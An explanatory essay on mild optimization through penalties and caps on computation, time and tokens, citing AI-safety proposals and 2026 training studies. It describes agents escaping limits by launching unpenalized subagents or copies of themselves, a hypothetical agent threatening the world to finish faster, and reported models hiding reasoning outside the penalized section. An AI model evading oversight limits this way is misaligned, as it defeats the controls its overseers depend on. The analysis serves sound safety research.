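Bounding utility answers Hobson's example, but Turner conceded that the buffer is simpler to work out for a constraint, since it depends only on the impacts. If catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, the designer can raise the cap tenfold between the first useful plan and the first catastrophe, which is a 9-buffer. The same facts guarantee only a 2-buffer under the scaled rule, or a 3.5-buffer with the refined condition. In general, the guaranteed range of penalty weights is never wider than the range of caps, because both versions of Theorem 11 multiply the ratio of impacts, or that ratio minus one, by a fraction that is never more than 1. A designer who trusts the impact measure but not the utility function has good reason to side with Hobson.

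### From impact to computation

Turner's proofs don't depend on what the penalized quantity is, so a designer can replace impact with computation throughout. The question is whether catastrophic plans use much more computation than good ones. For impact, researchers can choose a measure that makes catastrophes large. *Low impact agency* illustrates how a poor measure, such as the mass displaced, can fail. An AI's actions might tilt the Earth's balance very slightly and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. By that measure, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. Researchers can switch to a different measure, such as how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. A designer who penalizes computation can't adjust the measure this way, because the plan determines how much computation it needs.

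The three-plan example shows how much the ratio matters. The next table keeps the scores the same and changes only the computation that the extreme plan uses:

| Extreme plan's computation | Multiple of the modest plan's | Prices at which the agent is modest | Caps at which the agent is modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1.11 to 6.67 | 6 to 60 |
| 30 | 5 | 2.5 to 6.67 | 6 to 30 |
| 15 | 2.5 | none | 6 to 15 |
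| 9 | 1.5 | none | 6 to 9 |
| 5 | 0.83 | none | none |

(The agent switches to the extreme plan when the cap reaches the upper figure.)

An additive penalty can work only if the extreme plan uses more than 2.5 times as much computation as the modest one. A hard budget can work if the extreme plan uses any more computation than the modest one, although at 1.5 times as much the designer has little room for error. If the extreme plan uses less, neither can work.

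Turner's example has the same weakness. If catastrophes used 1.5 times as much computation as reasonable plans instead of 10 times, the product would be 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the guarantee would disappear. The refined condition gives only 0.25. The agent might still choose a reasonable plan at some penalty rate, but the designer could no longer rely on this.

The ratio depends partly on how the agent searches. Suppose that a plan in the top quarter is good enough and that the top 1 in 1,000 plans are catastrophes. An agent that draws plans at random needs 4 tries on average to find a good one and 1,000 to find a catastrophe, a ratio of 250. For the same plans, the halving search from the earlier example needs 2 steps to reach the top quarter and 10 to reach the catastrophes, a ratio of 5. As agents get better at searching, the gap in computation that the designer relies on can shrink.

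Lowering a penalty or raising a budget can also make an agent act hastily before it acts carefully, because care takes computation. In the earlier car-painting example, the careful plan scored 0.95 and used 60 units, and the hasty one scored 0.8 and used 10. If the designer starts with a high penalty per unit and lowers it, the agent begins to act hastily once the penalty falls below 0.08 and becomes careful only when it falls below 0.003. Raising a budget from zero produces the same order, with hasty work from 10 units and careful work from 60. A designer who stopped at the first sign of useful work would have an agent that might paint the wrong car.

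## Charging for time, and thinking done by someone else

Careful work usually takes longer than hasty work, and a clock is easier to read than a count of computations. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed charging an agent for time. Her agent maximizes

U(T) − λT

where T is the moment at which it stops, measured from the start of its deliberation, and U(T) is the score of the world as it stands at that moment. The agent chooses T along with the rest of its plan. U is bounded: it has a lowest possible value, Umin, and a highest, Umax.

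### The limit inside the price

An agent that stops at once keeps at least Umin. One that works until T keeps at most Umax − λT. Working until T can therefore be worthwhile only if

T ≤ (Umax − Umin) / λ

So an additive penalty on a bounded objective implies a hard limit, even though the designer never wrote one down.

Suppose U is the probability that the car is pink, and every two hours of work divide the chance of failure by ten. With a penalty of 0.01 per hour, the agent can never gain by working past 100 hours, because U is at most 1, but it stops after about 4.1 hours, with a 99.1% chance of success. A designer who wanted a limit of 10 hours would have to raise the penalty to 0.1 per hour, and the agent would then stop after 2.1 hours, with a 91.3% chance. Under a plain cap of 10 hours, it would work for all 10 and reach 99.999%.

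The 100-hour limit holds for every run only if the agent settles T before it starts. Suppose the agent is searching for the right shade of pink paint and decides each hour whether to continue. It has a 2% chance of finding the paint in any given hour, and finding it is worth 1 point. Another hour always adds 0.02 expected points and a penalty of 0.01, so the agent searches until it finds the paint. That takes 50 hours on average, but about 13% of searches last more than 100. The inequality then limits only the average, as it does for the agents penalized for each simulation. If the agent had to choose T in advance, it would stop after about 35 hours, with roughly an even chance of having found the paint.

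### Why time, and why the agent chooses it

Linsefors lets the agent choose T because the designer doesn't know when the returns on a task will start to diminish. A fixed deadline might cut a hard task short or leave the agent hours to perfect an easy one. The designer still sets a maximum through U and λ.

She prefers penalizing time to penalizing impact because she thinks it is almost impossible to measure impact in a way that is neutral about human values. The world can vary in too many ways, while time varies in only one and doesn't depend on anyone's values. She also prefers physical time to clock ticks or computing operations because it covers both planning and carrying out the plan, which she expects to leave fewer loopholes. Her example is delegation, since time still passes while a helper works. She describes this preference as an intuition.

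The agent may also keep working after T. If it is not quite sure that T has passed, it will keep maximizing U as if T hasn't, because only the cases in which T hasn't passed affect its score. As those cases become less likely, the agent's behavior becomes stranger. Linsefors suggests adding to the score the probability that the agent is off at T. "Off" means that a person who saw the state of the world would agree that the agent, its subagents and its successors had all stopped. She would have the same person confirm that the world was no worse than before. Adding a probability widens the range of the score by 1, so in the car example the limit on working time doubles to 200 hours.

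One reader thought the time charge might make the agent more truthful with this judge, because deceiving a person takes effort and the agent has a reason to finish quickly. In response to the proposal, another reader said that a world can look fine at T and still contain something that will go wrong later.

### Haste and hard search

Readers also asked how an engineer could set λ safely, and one noted that a large enough λ makes the agent safe but useless. The proposal leaves the choice to the engineer, so it doesn't resolve the calibration dilemma.

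The same reader doubted that an agent penalized for time is safe at any λ. Suppose the agent must obtain a widget, and ordering the parts normally takes 500 hours. If it seizes some weapons and threatens the world, the factory's staff will work without rest and finish in 100. If success is worth 1 point and both plans are certain to succeed, a penalty of 0.001 per hour leaves the order with 0.5 points and the threat with 0.9. Lowering λ narrows the gap, but the threat scores higher at any positive λ. A cap has an advantage here because it doesn't reward finishing early. Under a cap of 600 hours, both plans would score 1 point, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the threat unless it was also more reliable.

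Another reader objected that the agent still takes a maximum over all plans and all values of T, which is hardly mild. The reader added that the penalty should presumably cover the search itself, but that it is unclear how much control the agent has over its own search. Linsefors starts the clock when deliberation starts, so the penalty does cover search time, but a fast machine uses very little of it. At 0.01 points per hour, an agent that checks a million plans a second loses about three trillionths of a point for each. In the ticket model, that penalty leads it to examine about 424,000 plans on average, which takes less than half a second. A machine twice as fast would halve the penalty per plan, even with λ unchanged.

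Another objection was that the agent could make T very small by creating a powerful subagent and then turning itself off. This works if U gives credit at T for a job that is unfinished but likely to be completed. The reader who raised the objection suggested rewarding only what the agent has achieved by T, so that a subagent's later work earns nothing. Linsefors's test for being off would also rule out the plan, provided that the judge could recognize a subagent.

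### When a helper does the thinking

Yudkowsky describes the general problem on Arbital. Even a person who wants to avoid unreasonable effort may, if clever enough, build an AI to do the job because that is easier. Building the AI takes little effort, but the AI may then search as hard as it can. He therefore wants the AI's optimizing to count against the agent that built it, though building a helper that is itself mild might be acceptable. It is hard to decide where to stop counting, since even a thermostat forces one part of the world toward a target.

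A budget and a penalty fail in the same way if they count only the agent's own thinking. The agent in the first worked example scores 100c/(c + 10) after c units of thought. Suppose it can use 2 units to launch a helper that does 1,000 units of thought, which earns 99 points. A cap of 10 units permits this, because the agent has used only 2. With a penalty of 2.5 points per unit, the agent nets 25 points by thinking for itself and 94 by delegating.

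Making either limit stricter does not help much. Once the penalty reaches 10 per unit, the agent gains nothing from its own thinking, but it still gains from launching the helper until the penalty reaches 49.5. Between those two values, the agent looks almost idle while the helper runs at full strength. Only a cap below 2 units would prevent the launch, and under such a cap the agent scores less than 17 points on its own.

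Research on impact penalties found the same fault. One common design penalizes the difference between what happens after the agent's action and what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out that this difference is zero whenever the agent does nothing. After building a subagent, an agent can therefore avoid all further penalties by doing nothing, whatever the subagent does.

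The obvious fix, penalizing the agent for building subagents, requires a way to identify them. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, calls identifying a subagent in general "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspects that it has no solution. He adds that the penalty would also have to exceed what the agent gains by building one. In the example above, delegation would still score far higher even with a 20-point penalty for launching a helper.

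A rule that counts too much computation is also a problem. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment wants the agent to be responsible for the thinking of its delegates and successors, but not for all the thinking that people will ever do. If an agent publishes a useful proof, for example, thousands of mathematicians may spend years on it. One of Linsefors's readers suggested charging for all the computation within a region of space and time, which would count every helper inside it but also the mathematicians. The reader expected this quantity to be hard to define.

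### What the clock misses

Measuring physical time removes the need to decide who counts as a helper, because an hour passes at the same rate for everyone. But many helpers can think during the same hour. If one agent can examine ten plans before a deadline, a hundred helpers can examine 1,000 in the same time. In the ticket model, where one plan in 1,000 is a high-scoring disaster, this raises the chance of picking a disaster from about 1% to about 63%.

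In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes a mode in which a lead coding agent creates teammates, gives each a task and exchanges messages with them while they all edit the same files. DeepSeek compared these teams with single agents on two programming benchmarks, stopping every run at a wall-clock deadline. The teams did better on both benchmarks at every deadline.

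| Benchmark | Deadline | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 13.59% | 12.79% |
| ProgramBench | Best result | 30.04% | 20.39% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 13.50% | 10.50% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 32.90% | 28.20% |

(The ProgramBench figures are the share of runs that scored at least 0.95, on 172 tasks. The team reached its best result with a deadline of 8 hours.)

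DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the best team configurations it had seen with the best single-agent results available, which favors whichever side had more attempts. It had also trained the model to delegate, so the agent was not escaping a limit. The results do show that quality can rise by half without breaking a deadline, because the deadline limits how long agents think but not how many of them think.

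The training reward penalizes time much as Linsefors's does. It combines task success with a bonus for delegating and communicating, then subtracts a penalty for the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another. Suppose the lead plans for 5 minutes, four teammates work in parallel for 15 minutes each, and the lead checks the result for another 5. The agents do 70 minutes of work, but the penalty applies to only 25. *Parason* (2026) uses a similar reward, which penalizes the longest chain of tokens, to train a single model that can split its reasoning into parallel branches. Some branches are rival attempts at the same problem, which use more tokens in total but let the model search more widely.

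Teams of agents lose much of their advantage when every agent's tokens count toward the budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same total number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.0%. Teams did better on average with 100 tokens, but that budget was too small for either kind of system to reason usefully. Across the larger budgets, single agents were the best system or statistically tied with the best.

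Tran and Kiela's explanation is that a teammate's message is derived from information a single agent could have read directly, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than its source does. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent handles a long or confusing text badly, which may well happen in real programming projects.

The evidence on this point is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, two kinds of team beat repeated sampling from one model by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points at comparable computation. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) found that debate scored 1.5 points lower on the same benchmark than a vote among samples that used as many tokens. He also reviewed nine published studies, in which teams averaged 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a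 matched budget. All these differences are smaller than DeepSeek's ten-point gap on ProgramBench, though the effect of teamwork may differ between exam questions and day-long programming tasks.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that an evaluation could hold equal: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples and the use of outside tools. The choice can greatly affect the comparison. A debate among five agents over two rounds makes ten calls to the model but takes only about as long as two consecutive calls. Each agent also has to read what the others wrote, so by his formula the debate uses as many tokens as 20 ordinary samples if the model writes half the tokens in each sample.

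Linsefors is right that an agent cannot escape a time limit by delegating. The limit also covers time spent by helpers the designer doesn't know about, such as a hired programmer or a model on another company's servers. But it restricts computation only if the designer also controls how many machines can run at once. A token total across all agents covers parallel work, but only by helpers whose tokens the designer can count.

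### Can a leaky penalty protect itself?

Kinniment argues that a penalty for thinking may be useful even if the agent can evade it. Suppose an agent can, at any step, choose an action that moves its thinking somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. Such actions score extremely well, so a maximizer that searched all its options would choose one immediately. But on the first step the penalty still applies to the agent's search, so it takes the first action that is good enough. If many ordinary actions are good enough, it will probably take one of those.

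In the ticket model, if one plan in 1,000 is an escape that outscores everything else, an agent that is penalized 0.005 per plan takes an escape in 1% of steps. When a commenter asked whether the agent would just build a copy of itself without the constraint, Kinniment answered that this was the kind of case she had in mind. Even a crude measure might make the agent search less and so be less likely to find that plan.

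Kinniment cautions that the protection and the mildness depend on each other. An agent that escapes completely incurs no penalty for thinking at the next step and goes back to maximizing. If the chance of escape is a constant 1% per step, about 37% of agents (0.99^100) are still mild after 100 steps, and fewer than 1% are after 500. Keeping 95% of agents mild for 100 steps would require a chance of about one in 2,000 per step. She concludes that a designer would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or another safeguard.

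Assuming a constant chance of escape may be too optimistic. A partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, so the agent searches more at the next step and is more likely to find another escape. In the ticket model, an escape that cut the effective penalty to a quarter would double the chance of a further escape to 2%. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause a sudden change from satisficing to maximizing, for instance when a designer adjusts the strength of the penalty.

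The argument also weakens if the agent plans ahead. With a penalty of 0.005 points per draw, the ticket agent nets 0.9 points per step. With free thinking it could get close to 1, so an escape is worth about 0.1 points for each remaining step, or 10 points with 100 steps to go. Finding an escape takes 1,000 draws on average, which adds up to a penalty of 5 points. An agent that knew these figures would start looking for an escape on its first step, and the penalty would give no protection. With fewer than about 50 steps left, the agent would lose more points by searching than it would gain by escaping. Self-protection is therefore more plausible for short tasks, or for agents that don't know what they could gain by escaping.

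### A model that moved its reasoning

In one case, a length penalty failed without any subagent being involved, because it counted only some of the model's tokens. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, trained small language models to reason briefly enough to run on a phone. These models write out their reasoning in a marked section and then give an answer. In early training runs, the penalty applied only to tokens in the reasoning section. The model soon learned to close that section early and continue reasoning at length in the answer, where the penalty didn't apply.

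The researchers report that they stopped this evasion by basing the penalty on the length of the whole response. Their final reward multiplies the score for a correct answer by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the response runs past its target length, rather than subtracting a fixed amount per token.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in models that learn when to skip reasoning. Several training methods give a larger reward for a correct answer without reasoning, and they count a response as non-thinking if its first token closes the reasoning section. A model can close the section immediately and then reason anyway. When Gan and colleagues tested an early version of one such model, AutoThink, on competition mathematics, its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses that openly included reasoning.

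A single length limit for all non-thinking responses did not prevent hidden reasoning, because a plain answer to a hard question can be longer than a full chain of reasoning about an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question. They take the model's openly reasoned responses to that question, average the length of the part after the reasoning, and allow a non-thinking response twice that length. A longer response earns a negative reward even if its answer is correct. Hidden reasoning then appeared in fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses on every benchmark they tested.

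Both repairs work on models whose visible reasoning all passes through one stream of text, which the trainer can measure in full. A coding agent that can start programs or call other models can have reasoning done outside that stream, and a count of the agent's own tokens would miss it.

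## Training language models to use fewer tokens

A language model writes its response one token at a time. Before answering a hard question, it may write out its working in a reasoning trace, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Each token takes a broadly similar amount of computation, so the length of the whole response, including the trace, is a reasonable measure of C. Because tokens are easy to count, a trainer can easily apply either a hard budget or an additive penalty, and several research groups have tried both.

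The models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer of each attempt and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes each token as an action, with a reward that often arrives only after the last token. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer of 50 tokens then earns as much as one of 2,000, so the reward does not discourage rambling.

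Researchers want shorter responses because generating tokens takes time and money. Most of their experiments use mathematics problems with known answers. The objective in these problems is close to what the designer wants, so a longer search would find few flaws in it to exploit. The results therefore show how token limits and penalties work in training, but not whether either makes an agent safer.

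### Three problems with one allowance

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve three mathematics problems in a single response within a fixed token limit. The limit was 5,120 tokens for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 8,000 for one with 4 billion. The reward was 2 points multiplied by the share of problems solved, plus 1 point if every answer was in the required format. It included no penalty for length, but a model that used too many tokens on the first problem could run out before the third.

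This allowance caps the whole response in each run and sets an average budget for each problem. The smaller model had about 1,700 tokens per problem on average, but it could use 3,000 on a hard problem if it used about 1,000 on each of the others.

The researchers measured the length of the model's answers to sample questions and aimed for a cap of about half that. For the smaller model, a cap of 4,096 tokens reduced accuracy, while a cap of 6,144 saved fewer tokens.

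They then tested the models on one problem at a time, with up to 32,768 tokens for each. The table compares each model with the version they started from:

| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy (points) | 1.5B: tokens | 4B: accuracy (points) | 4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | −6.7 | −62.6% | +13.3 | −15.8% |
| AMC 2023 | +2.5 | −53.8% | +2.5 | −31.8% |
| Minerva | +5.1 | −53.9% | +2.2 | −27.1% |
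| MATH-500 | −3.8 | −39.8% | +0.4 | −27.7% |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −58.0% | +1.9 | −18.0% |

Both models used fewer tokens on all five benchmarks. The larger model also became more accurate on all of them, while the smaller one became less accurate on two. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's loss there is two problems and the larger model's gain is four. The smaller model's loss on MATH-500 is better evidence of a real decline, since it is 19 problems out of 500. Some of the gains may have come from the extra training alone, because the comparison is with the starting models, which had no further training.

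The models stayed concise after the cap was removed, but it no longer limited how many tokens they used. In testing, the larger model used an average of 17,498 tokens on each AIME problem, more than twice the budget that three problems had shared in training. A designer who needs a firm limit after training still has to enforce one.

### A charge that led to collapse

Yang and colleagues also tried an explicit length penalty. They subtracted the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum length, from the reward, so the penalty could never exceed 1 point. Correctness was worth up to 2 points in one run and 5 in another. In both runs, the model's responses became short and broken, and its accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that hard constraints "fundamentally outperform soft penalties" for controlling length.

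The collapsed models scored poorly even on the reward they were trained to maximize. With correctness worth 2 points, a response that uses every token and solves all three problems earns 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points, including the point for format. A very short response with three wrong answers earns at most 1. With correctness worth 5 points, the two scores are 5 and 1. The best policy under the token penalty was therefore to solve the problems as briefly as possible. The models may have collapsed because of how they learned, rather than because the penalty made collapse the best policy.

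A model that solves only some of its problems and uses every token must solve more than half of them to outscore short wrong responses when a correct answer is worth 2 points, and more than a fifth when it is worth 5. Without the token penalty, solving any of them would be enough. Early in training, before the model has found short solutions that work, the penalty can therefore make short wrong responses score better than attempting to solve the problems. Once the model stops making those attempts, it produces few correct answers to learn from.

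The experiment also tested only one form of penalty, a fixed amount per token for both right and wrong answers. Two runs of that design can't show that caps are generally better than penalties.

A driving experiment had the opposite result. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan a car's route. In one version, the reward fell to zero if the car broke any of several rules, such as leaving the drivable area. In another, the model was rewarded for progress and comfort and penalized separately for violations, and the algorithm adjusted the penalty weights until violations were rare enough. On real road scenes, the combined score for safety and progress was 0.612 with the all-or-nothing reward and 0.774 with the adjustable penalties. The model had scored 0.651 before this training, so the all-or-nothing reward made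 it worse.

The two results are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. The all-or-nothing reward gives a plan that breaks one rule the same score as a plan that breaks them all, so the model can't learn which plan was closer to acceptable. The token cap still allows partial credit, since a response that solves two problems before reaching the cap gets a higher reward than one that solves none.

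A length limit without partial credit can fail too. In one version of *ExpThink* (2026), a correct answer over the limit received no reward, the same as a wrong one. The model learned to write very short answers, and its accuracy fell. Giving correct answers over the limit 0.3 points partly restored the accuracy, and the paper's standard setting gives them 0.5.

### When only length separates the answers

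The learning algorithm can make a small charge much stronger than it looks. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of scores in the group

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to an easy question and all four are correct, so each earns 1 point minus a charge for length:

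| Tokens | Score at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | Score at 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | Advantage at either price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.7 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.6 | −1.34 |

Making the charge ten times as large has no effect on the advantages, because it also makes the standard deviation ten times as large. Without a charge, the four scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the question. Even the smallest charge therefore trains the model to be brief as strongly as a large one would. *LEAD* (2026) derives this cancellation and notes that it also happens when every answer is wrong, in which case the model learns to give wrong answers in fewer tokens.

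When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same penalty has almost no effect. If the two longest answers were right and the two shortest wrong, a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens would give advantages of about +1 to both right answers and −1 to both wrong ones, and length would account for differences of only about 0.02. The effective strength of the penalty therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the model, which changes as it learns. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that slight changes in the strength of a penalty can noticeably redirect training for this kind of reason.

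Lee and colleagues tested how much it matters whether wrong answers incur the charge. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, comparing 16 answers at a time, and gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 points for brevity. In some runs they also charged wrong answers for length. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 training steps, the results were:

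| Weight of the charge on wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

A weight of 0.01 is thirty times smaller than the bonus for correct answers, yet training collapsed. It also collapsed in one of the two runs without any charge on wrong answers, so these five runs alone don't show that the charge was responsible. The wider comparison is stronger. Training collapsed in all eight cases with a continuous charge on wrong answers, but in only one of six where the length term applied only to correct answers or took the form of a single threshold. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign for wrong answers and would reward length, but its text and proof treat the term as a charge.)

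The paper's explanation has two parts. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty applies a slight but constant pressure to shorten wrong answers, which adds up over many steps. In groups where every answer is wrong, length alone determines the advantages. Lee and colleagues write that these advantages become infinite as the answers approach the same length, but under their formula, the advantages in a group of two are always +1 and −1. Instead, the effect per token of difference grows without limit, so a difference of 5 tokens can change the model as much as one of 5,000.

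Training can also make correct answers less likely without dividing by the standard deviation. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, describes a reward that gives correct answers 1 point if they are no longer than the median correct answer and less if they are longer. Suppose a longer correct answer earns half a point and a wrong answer earns zero. If four of eight answers are correct, two of them long, the group's average is 0.375 and the long correct answers are above it. If six are correct, three of them long, the average is 0.5625 and the long correct answers fall below it, so training makes them less likely.

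With a half-point deduction, this reversal begins once more than two thirds of the answers are correct. The model is therefore pushed hardest to drop its longer solutions on questions it almost always answers correctly. *Think Twice* proposes setting any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. The developers devised this remedy after training their reasoning model and did not retrain the model with it.

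### Charges that hold up better

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes the reward for failing quickly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version that also accounts for problem difficulty. It compares each correct answer's length with the average for correct answers to the same problem, and converts the difference into a deduction between zero and a maximum the designer sets. With a maximum of 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8 points, and even an extremely long one earns at least 0.6. An average-length answer to a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens therefore gets the same deduction as one to an easy problem that needs 500.

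However, a penalty relative to the average length keeps favoring shorter answers, however short they already are. If every answer becomes half as long, the average also halves, and answers longer than the new average still lose points. The designer has to either rely on lost accuracy to stop the shortening or end the training.

Lee and colleagues give a brevity bonus only to correct answers and adjust its size during training according to accuracy. The bonus depends on how an answer's length compares with a target, which is updated using the recent lengths of correct answers. At each adjustment, the bonus grows by 2% if accuracy has held up and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by more than two points. The trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, which is 62% fewer than before, and was almost as accurate. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, its accuracy fell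 from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Girgis and colleagues change the group comparison instead of the charge. They show that when an algorithm adds up the parts of a score before standardizing it, each part has an effective weight of

nominal weight × (standard deviation of that part / standard deviation of the total)

If every answer is correct, only length varies, so its nominal weight cancels, as in the example with four correct answers. The proposed remedy is to standardize correctness and length separately, then combine them using the nominal weights. A weight of 0.01 on length then has a small effect even when all the answers are correct.

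They tested this on school mathematics problems, unusually making brevity the objective and correctness one of the constraints. When the algorithm combined the parts before standardizing them, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 120 tokens and answered 73.1% of the problems correctly. When the algorithm standardized the parts first, the model averaged 257 tokens and answered 88.7% correctly. Smaller models also became more accurate and used more tokens when the parts were standardized first.

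With this remedy, however, the penalty per token is no longer fixed. A hundred extra tokens are penalized more when the responses in a group have similar lengths than when their lengths vary widely. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original penalized objective. Everett's proof that a fixed penalty per unit of a resource solves a budget problem therefore doesn't carry over directly.

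### Learning a price from a budget

A designer who knows how many tokens to allow can let the training algorithm find the penalty per token, as in the earlier experiment with simulated robots. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the problem of maximizing average reward while keeping the average response length to at most B tokens. They chose to limit the average because an olympiad problem normally needs more tokens than simple arithmetic.

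The score for an answer of C tokens is

score = reward − λ × max((C − B)/B, 0)

Here the unit of computation is one budget's worth of tokens, so λ is the charge for exceeding the budget by 100%. An answer within the budget incurs no charge. After each batch of answers, the algorithm updates the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (average length / B − 1)

The step size η determines how quickly the price changes. The algorithm also keeps λ between zero and a ceiling.

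Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, λ is 0.2 and η is 0.01. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens exceeds the budget by half, so it earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 points, while a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns the full point. The algorithm compares the answers to each question and adjusts the model. If the batch averages 2,600 tokens, 30% above the budget, λ rises to 0.203. If the next batch averages 1,800 tokens, λ falls to 0.202. If the average stays below the budget long enough, λ reaches zero and the model trains on correctness alone.

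The ceiling on the penalty weight keeps the algorithm from rewarding short wrong answers more than long correct ones. If no response can exceed 4,000 tokens, the ceiling for a budget of 2,000 is 1. At that weight, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer within the budget, and every shorter correct answer earns more.

Penalizing only the excess tokens departs from the standard method, which penalizes every token and rewards an answer for being under budget. Liu and colleagues also tried the standard method. On one small mathematics model, average accuracy in training fell from 40% to 8%, and responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The model then recovered and finished with almost the same accuracy and length as the model trained with the new penalty. It probably recovered because the penalty per token falls whenever responses are shorter than the budget,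 which eventually removes the pressure that caused the collapse. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the penalty stayed fixed after the collapse. The recovery also supports the view that a collapse can be a failure of learning, since the model later did well under the same kind of penalty.

The new penalty no longer matches the original budget problem exactly. A theorem in the paper limits the resulting loss of reward to the budget B divided by the maximum length. For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the limit is 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the guarantee is weak in this setting. Liu and colleagues call it conservative and rely on experiments to show that the actual loss is small.

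The main experiments used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The table gives its average results on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| Correctness only | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Fixed λ of 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| Fixed λ of 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| Fixed λ of 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Learned λ, budget of 1,000 | 47.05% | 1,643 |
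| Learned λ, budget of 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |

(The runs with a fixed λ also used a budget of 1,000 tokens, above which the charge began.)

With a budget of 2,000, the model used less than half as many tokens as before and lost less than one point of accuracy. A second model, DeepSeek-1.5B, used 71% fewer tokens with a budget of 1,500 and lost about two points.

The fixed penalty weights illustrate the calibration dilemma. The lowest barely shortened responses compared with training on correctness alone, so the cancellation in groups of correct answers does not give every small penalty a strong effect. The highest shortened responses to about 1,500 tokens but lowered accuracy to almost ten points below the starting model's. The learned weight reached a similar length with accuracy 5.5 points higher.

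That gap may arise because a fixed penalty applies the same pressure from the first training step, before the model has learned to reason briefly. If each run had found the best policy for its penalty, a well-chosen fixed penalty should have done about as well as a learned one. The experiment also tried only three fixed penalties, so one between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better than these results suggest.

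The penalties caused only part of the shortening. Training on correctness alone made the responses a third shorter, probably because the researchers stopped every response at about 4,000 tokens during training. Experiments that seem to test only a penalty often impose a cap like this too. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that, across the field, it is unclear how much of the reported savings comes from length rewards and how much from other features of training, such as the maximum response length.

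The learned token penalty makes the designer's job easier because the method needs little tuning. Changing the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 shifted accuracy by at most about half a point and length by at most about 70 tokens. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens added 3.2 points of accuracy, which gives a rough shadow price of 0.3 points per extra hundred tokens.

The budget limited only the average length during training. In testing, the model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on the MATH benchmark but 3,976 on the harder AIME 2024. Its overall average of 2,462 exceeded the budget because the mix of problems was different from that in training.

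### One model with many prices

DeepSeek trained its V4.1-Flash model to work at many prices and lets the user choose among them. The user's choice is an effort level from 1 to 100, which appears as a line in the model's instructions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how the company taught the model what the numbers mean. During training, the model answered each problem at several effort levels, and the reward included a deduction for length:

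deduction = min(D, λ(b) × C)

where b is the effort level, C is the number of reasoning tokens and D is the largest deduction possible. The price falls exponentially as effort rises:

λ(b) = λ₀ × exp(−(b − b₀)/τ)

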